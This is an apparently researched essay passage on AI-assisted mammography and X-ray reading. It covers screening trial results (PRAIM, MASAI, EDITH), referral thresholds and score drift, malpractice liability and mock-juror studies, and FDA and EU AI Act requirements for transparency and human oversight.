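The PRAIM study used two thresholds but kept both radiologists. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Vara's software computed a score between 0 and 1 but did not display it. It tagged the least suspicious 56.7% of examinations "normal" in the worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net" alerted any radiologist who judged the examination unsuspicious and showed the location of the suspected cancer. The radiologist could then change the assessment or keep it. The software displayed no result for the rest.

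After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one radiologist used the AI software and 5.7 when neither did, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rates were 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000, a difference that chance could explain.

The adjustment matters because the study was not randomized. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and some chose after seeing the "normal" tag. They read the tagged examinations with the AI software and switched to their usual software, which had better tools for difficult cases, for the rest. This left the group without AI with more suspicious examinations. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues weighted the data to account for each examination's tag and the radiologists who read it, and several alternative analyses gave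 similar results. The groups may still differ in ways that were not measured, so this is weaker evidence than MASAI.

The safety net alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, and in 204 of those cases the woman had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but a second radiologist also read each scan and might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for women with cancer.

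Radiologists using the AI software found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations it tagged "normal", or 0.13 per 1,000. Without the software, radiologists found 25 among 107,164 examinations it would have tagged the same way, or 0.23 per 1,000. The tag may have made radiologists less careful, but the counts are small, and chance could nearly explain the difference. The radiologists' choice of software may also have contributed.

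### The British trial

A larger randomized trial, Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH), will invite nearly 700,000 women, and The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on December 4, 2026 that recruitment had started. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* (2025) had reported a planned start in April 2025. Zhang's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, lists Cambridgeshire as the first of 30 planned sites. The trial has no results yet.

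The trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes the design. Each centre uses one AI product, and chance decides which of these procedures it follows on a given clinic day:

- **Standard reading.** Two human readers examine each mammogram.
- **AI as second reader.** One person reads the mammogram, and the AI then looks for cancers that person may have missed.
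- **AI first.** The AI rates the likelihood of cancer. One person reads the mammogram if it is low and two if it is high, and they know the AI's rating. A very high score always sends the case to arbitration, in which one or more people make the final decision.

The researchers will compare each AI procedure with standard reading. They are looking for at least one extra cancer per 1,000 women and will accept no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. Recruitment should end in November 2028. Interval cancers will take longer to count because Britain screens women every three years. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

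### Why these trials cannot credit the display

A randomized trial such as MASAI can show what happens when a screening programme replaces one whole procedure with another, which is what a health service needs to know before adopting the new one. But the trial cannot show which part of the new procedure caused any difference in results.

The two groups in MASAI differed in how many radiologists read each mammogram, whether they saw a score, whether they saw marks, and whether they had instructions to recall the highest-scoring women. Any of these could have increased the number of cancers found. Lång and colleagues meant the scores to make radiologists more willing to recall women with high scores and less willing to recall those with low ones. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if the marks led to most of the increase, or if radiologists read more carefully when no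 colleague would check a low-scoring examination.

To measure the effect of the displayed score, researchers would need another group in which the software assigned the same number of readers but hid the score from them. They would need a further group without marks to measure what the marks contributed. EDITH has neither group, and its two AI procedures differ in both when the AI is used and how many people read each mammogram.

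Radiologists in MASAI worked with AI output and did well, but the trial did not test whether they would have done better without seeing the score, or whether the AI could have decided the low-scoring cases alone. Its results therefore do not contradict Agarwal and colleagues.

### Cancers that nobody looks for

The most serious objection to letting the AI decide alone is that it will miss cancers a radiologist would have found. Several studies allow an estimate of how many. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* used 2,652 mammograms from earlier reader studies, and *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* used 122,969 Norwegian examinations. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) reports on 30,724 Norwegian examinations with tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin layers. The last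 two rows are estimates for the same approach based on the results of PRAIM and MASAI, assuming that two radiologists read everything else.

| Data | Examinations left unread | Reading avoided | Detected cancers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reader studies | Scores 1–2 | 17% | 1% |
| Earlier reader studies | Scores 1–5 | 47% | 7% |
| Norwegian mammograms | Scores 1–5 | 50% | About 2% |
| Norwegian mammograms | Scores 1–9 | About 90% | About 13% |
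| Norwegian tomosynthesis | All but high-risk | About 70% | 2.7% |
| PRAIM | Tagged "normal" | 57% | 1.6% |
| MASAI, AI group | Scores 1–7 | 76% | 2.5% |

Moderate thresholds would miss a small number of cancers. In MASAI, leaving examinations with scores of 1 to 7 unread would have saved about 5,000 readings for each cancer missed. At Lång and colleagues' assumed rate of 50 examinations an hour, that is about 100 hours of a radiologist's time. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the radiologist would do with those hours. A programme with long delays for women who already have symptoms might reasonably accept the missed cancers in return for that time.

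A programme could also make up the loss by finding more cancers in the examinations that radiologists still read. A trial with 31,301 women, summarized by the Institut national du cancer, compared standard double reading with a procedure in which the AI cleared low-risk examinations and two radiologists read the rest with its support. The AI procedure reduced the workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also increased recalls by 14.8%, too much to meet the trial's safety standard for recalls. Every woman's examination went through both procedures, so those the AI cleared still had a standard reading.

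Once radiologists stop reading these examinations, the programme also loses its quickest way of discovering the AI's mistakes. Checking a random sample would reveal few of them. If a programme left 30,000 examinations unread each year and radiologists checked 5% of them, they would read 1,500. At the rate in MASAI, they would expect to find a cancer about once every three years. The programme would have to rely mainly on interval cancers and the next screening round to reveal the rest.

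### Harder cases for the radiologist

If the AI handles the easy examinations, the ones left for radiologists take longer on average. In PRAIM, radiologists using the AI software averaged 39 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on the others. The examinations tagged "normal" made up 59% of their cases but only about 46% of their reading time, so removing them would save less time than the drop in readings suggests. MASAI counted readings but did not measure how long they took, so its time savings are also uncertain.

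A radiologist who reads only referred cases also sees a different mix of patients. In MASAI, 72 of every 1,000 women with a score of 10 had cancer, compared with about 6 of every 1,000 in the whole AI group. Knowing this could make a radiologist search more carefully, but also recall more women without cancer. A radiologist who knows that an examination has a low score may clear it too quickly. Accuracy measured on an ordinary mix of cases may therefore not hold after referral, which weakens both Verboom and colleagues' estimates and the allocation analysis.

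### When the thresholds move

Selective referral depends on thresholds that may not suit another hospital or scanner. In MASAI, which used one type of mammography machine, only 7.2% of examinations scored 10 instead of the intended 10%, so fewer women than planned had their scans read by two radiologists. In PRAIM, the developers used German data to set the thresholds, aiming to tag 60% of examinations "normal" and cover 1.5% with the safety net. The actual figures were 56.7% and 1.5%, even though the study included machines from five manufacturers and three updates to the AI models. Thresholds can therefore remain stable within one country's programme, but the earlier results from Switzerland and London show that they do not always do so.

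A fall in scores is more dangerous than a rise, because a rise soon shows up as extra work or recalls. Suppose that a new machine lowers the scores in the imagined programme, so that 750 of every 1,000 examinations fall below L and 15 remain above U. Under the rule that lets the AI decide at both ends, readings would drop from 760 to 470. This would look like a further saving, but some of the 150 extra unread examinations might show cancer.

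A programme can detect such a shift by tracking, for each machine, the share of examinations in each range of scores. This would miss a drop in the model's ability to rank cancers above normal examinations if the overall distribution of scores stayed the same. EDITH's researchers plan to test for such a drop near the end of the trial by running the competing AI products on stored mammograms and comparing their accuracy on each manufacturer's machines.

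## Who answers for an error, and how the form of output matters

Suppose a software update halves every score and nobody notices. A radiologist sees "pneumothorax: 17.5%" instead of 35%, finds nothing alarming on the X-ray and sends the patient home with a collapsing lung. The question of who is responsible can mean three different things.

Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame. The radiologist acted sensibly on the information available, so most of the blame lies with whoever released or installed the update without checking it. Legal liability is about who has to compensate the patient. A court decides that by legal tests, and its answer may differ from the moral one. Reconstruction is about whether anyone can establish afterwards what happened. If the hospital stored "17.5%" without the software's version number, investigators may never connect the update with the error.

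### The argument for keeping the radiologist in charge

One argument for showing probabilities and saliency maps is that they keep the radiologist accountable. It is fair to hold people responsible only for decisions they really made. A radiologist who sees only "negative" can accept or reject the answer but has little means of assessing it. With a probability and a map, the radiologist can weigh the evidence and so can fairly be held responsible for the result.

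*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* lists professional accountability among the reasons for explaining AI output, but notes that clinicians, hospitals and manufacturers may share the legal liability. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* argues that if nobody can tell how a model reached its answer, it is harder to establish what caused an error, and so whether the doctor or the developer was negligent.

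The argument works only if radiologists can interpret the output, have time to do so and are free to disagree with it.

There is good reason to doubt that radiologists can interpret probabilities and saliency maps well enough to recognize the model's errors. Seeing probabilities did not make the 227 radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment more accurate on average, and saliency maps often look much the same whether the model is right or wrong. Output that does not help radiologists recognize errors gives them little extra control over those errors.

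Another problem with the argument is that a radiologist who sees only "negative" can still read the mammogram. That is enough to make them responsible for missing a cancer that any competent colleague would have seen, whatever the software displayed. The form of the output matters more for subtle cancers, where the image is ambiguous.

In Kayser and colleagues' study, participants spent about 7 seconds longer on each case when the AI's advice came with a saliency map and a written explanation. At the 50 examinations an hour that the MASAI researchers assumed, this delay would add up to about six minutes an hour. A hospital that buys software to save time may not allow for the extra time.

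Radiologists are formally free to overrule the software, but their freedom in practice depends partly on what happens when they overrule it and are wrong.

### What mock jurors think of a disagreement

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that experts see few established precedents for how AI might change malpractice liability in fields like radiology. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that most malpractice cases settle out of court and that those that go to trial can take years.

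Lawsuits have lagged behind new imaging technology before. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites data from Cook County, Illinois, where the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than 10 years after the technology's introduction. The delay was 8 years for CT and 4 for MRI.

Researchers have therefore tested how members of the public would judge hypothetical cases. In a 2025 *NEJM AI* experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 people to act as jurors. 652 read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and 682 about one who had missed a lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five versions of the case and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

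| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

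When the AI had found the bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient was 16.6 percentage points higher than when the radiologist had not used AI (P = 0.01). The difference for the cancer was 13.5 points. An AI that had made the same mistake as the radiologist did not clearly help or harm the defence.

In the brain-bleed case, telling participants that half of the AI's positive results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient by 24 percentage points, to below the level without AI. In the cancer case, telling them the AI's error rates reduced the share by only 5.6 and 7.1 points. With about 136 people reading each version, chance could explain both of these smaller reductions.

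Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives Bernstein's explanation that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic to radiologists once they know it makes mistakes. Participants may also have been reasoning well. If half of an AI's flags are wrong, a flag gives a radiologist a much weaker reason to change a reading than jurors might otherwise assume.

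A lawyer could quote jurors very different error rates for the same software. Annalise Enterprise's figures at a threshold of 0.30 imply that about 54% of its flags would be false in the imagined department where 5% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, but only about 6% would be false on a test set where half of them do. Only the 54% figure would show jurors how much weight a radiologist in that department should have given a flag.

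The participants read a short description instead of sitting through a trial, so the percentages do not predict real verdicts. The differences between versions are more informative, because the researchers assigned the versions at random.

### The incentive to agree

Experiments on treatment advice also suggest that rejecting an AI can be legally risky. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and harmed the patient. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

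In both countries, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. American juries usually judge whether there was a breach by deciding between experts hired by each side, while German courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinions often settle the matter. The German physicians in the experiment took the role of these court-appointed experts.

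All participants read about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, all three groups rated doctors who followed it higher:

| Participants | Doctor followed the advice | Doctor rejected the advice |
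|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 |

Doctors who rejected this advice also departed from standard care, and both seem to have lowered their ratings. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, participants rated doctors about the same whether they gave that dose or kept to standard care. If only standard care had mattered, doctors who kept to it should have received higher ratings.

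In these experiments, disagreeing with the AI sometimes made a doctor look worse than agreeing with it, but the reverse was never clearly true. Grayson Baird, who worked on the brain-bleed study, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because being wrong would count against them.

Reporting something the AI missed carries little legal risk for a radiologist, but dismissing something it flagged could later become the centre of a lawsuit. Bernstein told Bettelheim that radiologists may respond with defensive medicine, ordering follow-up scans that raise costs and make patients anxious.

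### Reading twice

Bernstein's group then tested whether radiologists could reduce this penalty by changing how they work. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it twice, first without the AI's result and then with it.

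After a single reading, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% after two (P = 0.0002). The lower figure is close to the 56.3% found without AI in the earlier experiment, so reading twice may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. The experiment cannot show whether the number of readings or the unaided first reading made the difference. It is also unknown whether reading twice would help when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

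The effect on jurors was much larger than any effect on accuracy measured so far. In Pesapane and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed wrong suggestions almost as often when they had read the mammogram before seeing them. A hospital that adopted double reading on this evidence could therefore reduce its radiologists' legal risk without making patients much safer.

### Who chooses the threshold and takes the blame

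Critics can argue that reporting probabilities shifts blame for errors from the manufacturer to the radiologist. A manufacturer whose software reports a label usually chooses the threshold behind it and can be asked to defend that choice. If the software displays only a probability, the radiologist has to decide what level of risk calls for action, often without an agreed threshold and many times a day.

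A probability is also harder to prove wrong than a label. If the software reports "negative" and the patient has cancer, the report was wrong. If it reports 8%, one cancer doesn't show that the number was wrong, because about 8 in every 100 such patients would be expected to have cancer. To show that the number was too low, the patient's lawyer would need follow-up results for many patients who received it. If 20 of 100 had cancer, the estimate would clearly be wrong, but the manufacturer or the hospital would hold those records.

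The form of output could matter for claims against manufacturers. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* distinguishes a radiologist's liability, which depends on fault, from liability for defects in medical equipment. The EU's revised product liability directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A patient would still have to show that the software was defective, and one false negative label may look more like a defect than one cancer among patients given an 8% probability of cancer.

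A 2025 article by Johns Hopkins researchers, quoted by Bettelheim, found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers wrote that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology. Radiologists disagree about who should be liable. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected radiologists to take legal responsibility for harm from AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

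In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Legal protection would make it safer for radiologists to overrule a wrong flag, but broad protection could weaken their incentive to check the AI's answer.

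The worry about blame is a good objection to giving radiologists a probability without guidance on how to act on it, but a weaker objection to showing probabilities at all. If the hospital sets the threshold and keeps the probability visible, the hospital can answer for the threshold, the manufacturer for the accuracy of the probability, and the radiologist for the reading and any decision to depart from the threshold.

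### One missed cancer, three displays

Suppose a model gives a screening mammogram an 8% probability of cancer, and the radiologist judges it normal. A year later, doctors find a cancer in the area that influenced the model most. The table shows what the patient's file would contain under each of three displays.

| Display | What the file shows in hindsight | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Negative" | The software and the radiologist agreed | Which threshold turned 8% into "negative", and who chose it |
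| "8%" | The radiologist knew of some risk and did not recall the woman | What level of risk should have led to a recall |
| "8%" with a map on the lesion | The radiologist also had a mark on the place where the cancer was | Whether the model had responded to the cancer itself |

"Negative" is probably the safest record for the radiologist, since mock jurors did not judge a miss more harshly when the AI had also missed the abnormality. But the file would not show that the model had estimated the woman's risk at 8%. If the threshold for a positive result was 10%, an investigator would need the stored score to see how close she came to it.

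In a lawsuit over a missed cancer, both sides could use a reported probability of 8%. The patient's lawyer could point out that it is about 13 times the rate at which screening found cancer in the AI group of MASAI's first analysis. The defence could reply that 92 of every 100 women with that result do not have cancer. Whether the radiologist was careless depends on the risk at which a competent colleague would have recalled the woman. If the hospital had never agreed on a threshold, the court would have to consider what that risk was, already knowing that she had cancer.

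The map would strengthen jurors' hindsight bias. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that jurors find it hard to excuse a radiologist for missing an abnormality once somebody has pointed it out and they can see it. Here, the software would have marked it at the time. But a Grad-CAM patch can look identical whether the probability is 8% or 92%, so a bright colour is not evidence of a strong warning. A fairer exhibit would include the maps of other women who were given 8% and did not have cancer. Many of those maps would also have a patch over something.

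The mock-juror experiments described the AI's output only as finding or not finding the abnormality, so they do not show how jurors would react to a probability such as 8% or to a saliency map. Telling jurors that half of the AI's positive results are wrong helped the defence, and this is much like telling them that a flagged scan has a 50% chance of showing a bleed. A displayed probability might also help the defence, or jurors might see it as a risk that the radiologist knowingly took.

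The software can store more than it displays. Humpherys and Jones recommend an output record that identifies the version of every component, and checks that prevent a predicted label from being recorded as fact without anyone noticing. To reconstruct a decision, a hospital would also need the threshold, exactly what appeared on the screen, the radiologist's readings before and after seeing it, and the time of each. The times matter because an alert in the file does not prove that the radiologist saw it before reaching a conclusion. In the pulmonary embolism study, alerts usually arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan.

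### What the FDA requires

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if it analyses medical images. Congress exempted some clinical decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act, but *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* explains that the exemption does not cover software that acquires, processes or analyses a medical image. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid FDA oversight by adding an explanation to the software's output.

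The rules do restrict what some products can display. The FDA's regulation on radiological triage software (21 CFR 892.2080) covers products that notify clinicians of urgent scans without marking or highlighting a location in the original image. Their manufacturers must tell users about situations in which the software may fail and summarize its test results, including their statistical uncertainty.

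In June 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published broader, non-binding transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The agencies encourage manufacturers to explain a product's intended use, performance, limitations, data and monitoring, and, where appropriate, how the model works.

When Humpherys and Jones checked in September 2026, the FDA's main guidance on AI-enabled device software, from January 2025, was still a draft and not for implementation. In May 2026 the agency had finalized guidance on the human-factors information that manufacturers submit, which concerns how people use a device. Humpherys and Jones propose that manufacturers test whether users can distinguish the probability of an imaging category from the risk of disease, but the FDA does not require this.

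The FDA has allowed imaging AI products that display tags, marks or scores. It does not require one form of output for all products, and a manufacturer does not have to show a probability or explain each result.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classifies many medical devices that use AI as high-risk, but its main requirements for them do not apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed key obligations, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives August 2, 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products. Until then, imaging software must still comply with the EU's existing rules on medical devices.

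Article 13 requires providers, usually the manufacturers, to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organizations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's performance, limitations and human oversight measures. They must also describe any ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the Act does not require every product to have this ability.

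A label could meet this standard if the instructions gave the threshold and the sensitivity and specificity at that threshold. If hospitals couldn't tell whether a score of "8" meant an 8% chance of cancer or a position on a scale from 0 to 100, the score could fail the standard.

*Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, including through suitable interface tools. The system must enable these people to understand its capabilities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output.

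These provisions cover two premises of the accountability argument, interpretation and freedom to disagree, but a legal power to override the software does not remove the fear of a lawsuit. Article 14 also sets no minimum time for checking an output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a warning in the software would do little to help a radiologist who has too many scans to read.

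The Act does not require a label, a probability or a saliency map. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, its individual right to an explanation of a specific decision does not apply to medical devices. The review adds that the EU's data protection law (GDPR) does not create a general right to a technical explanation of every AI-assisted medical decision.

It is also unclear how regulators will judge whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is hard to define when a person understands a system well enough or has recognized their own automation bias. Official technical standards could provide more detail, and a manufacturer that follows them will be presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one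 such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.
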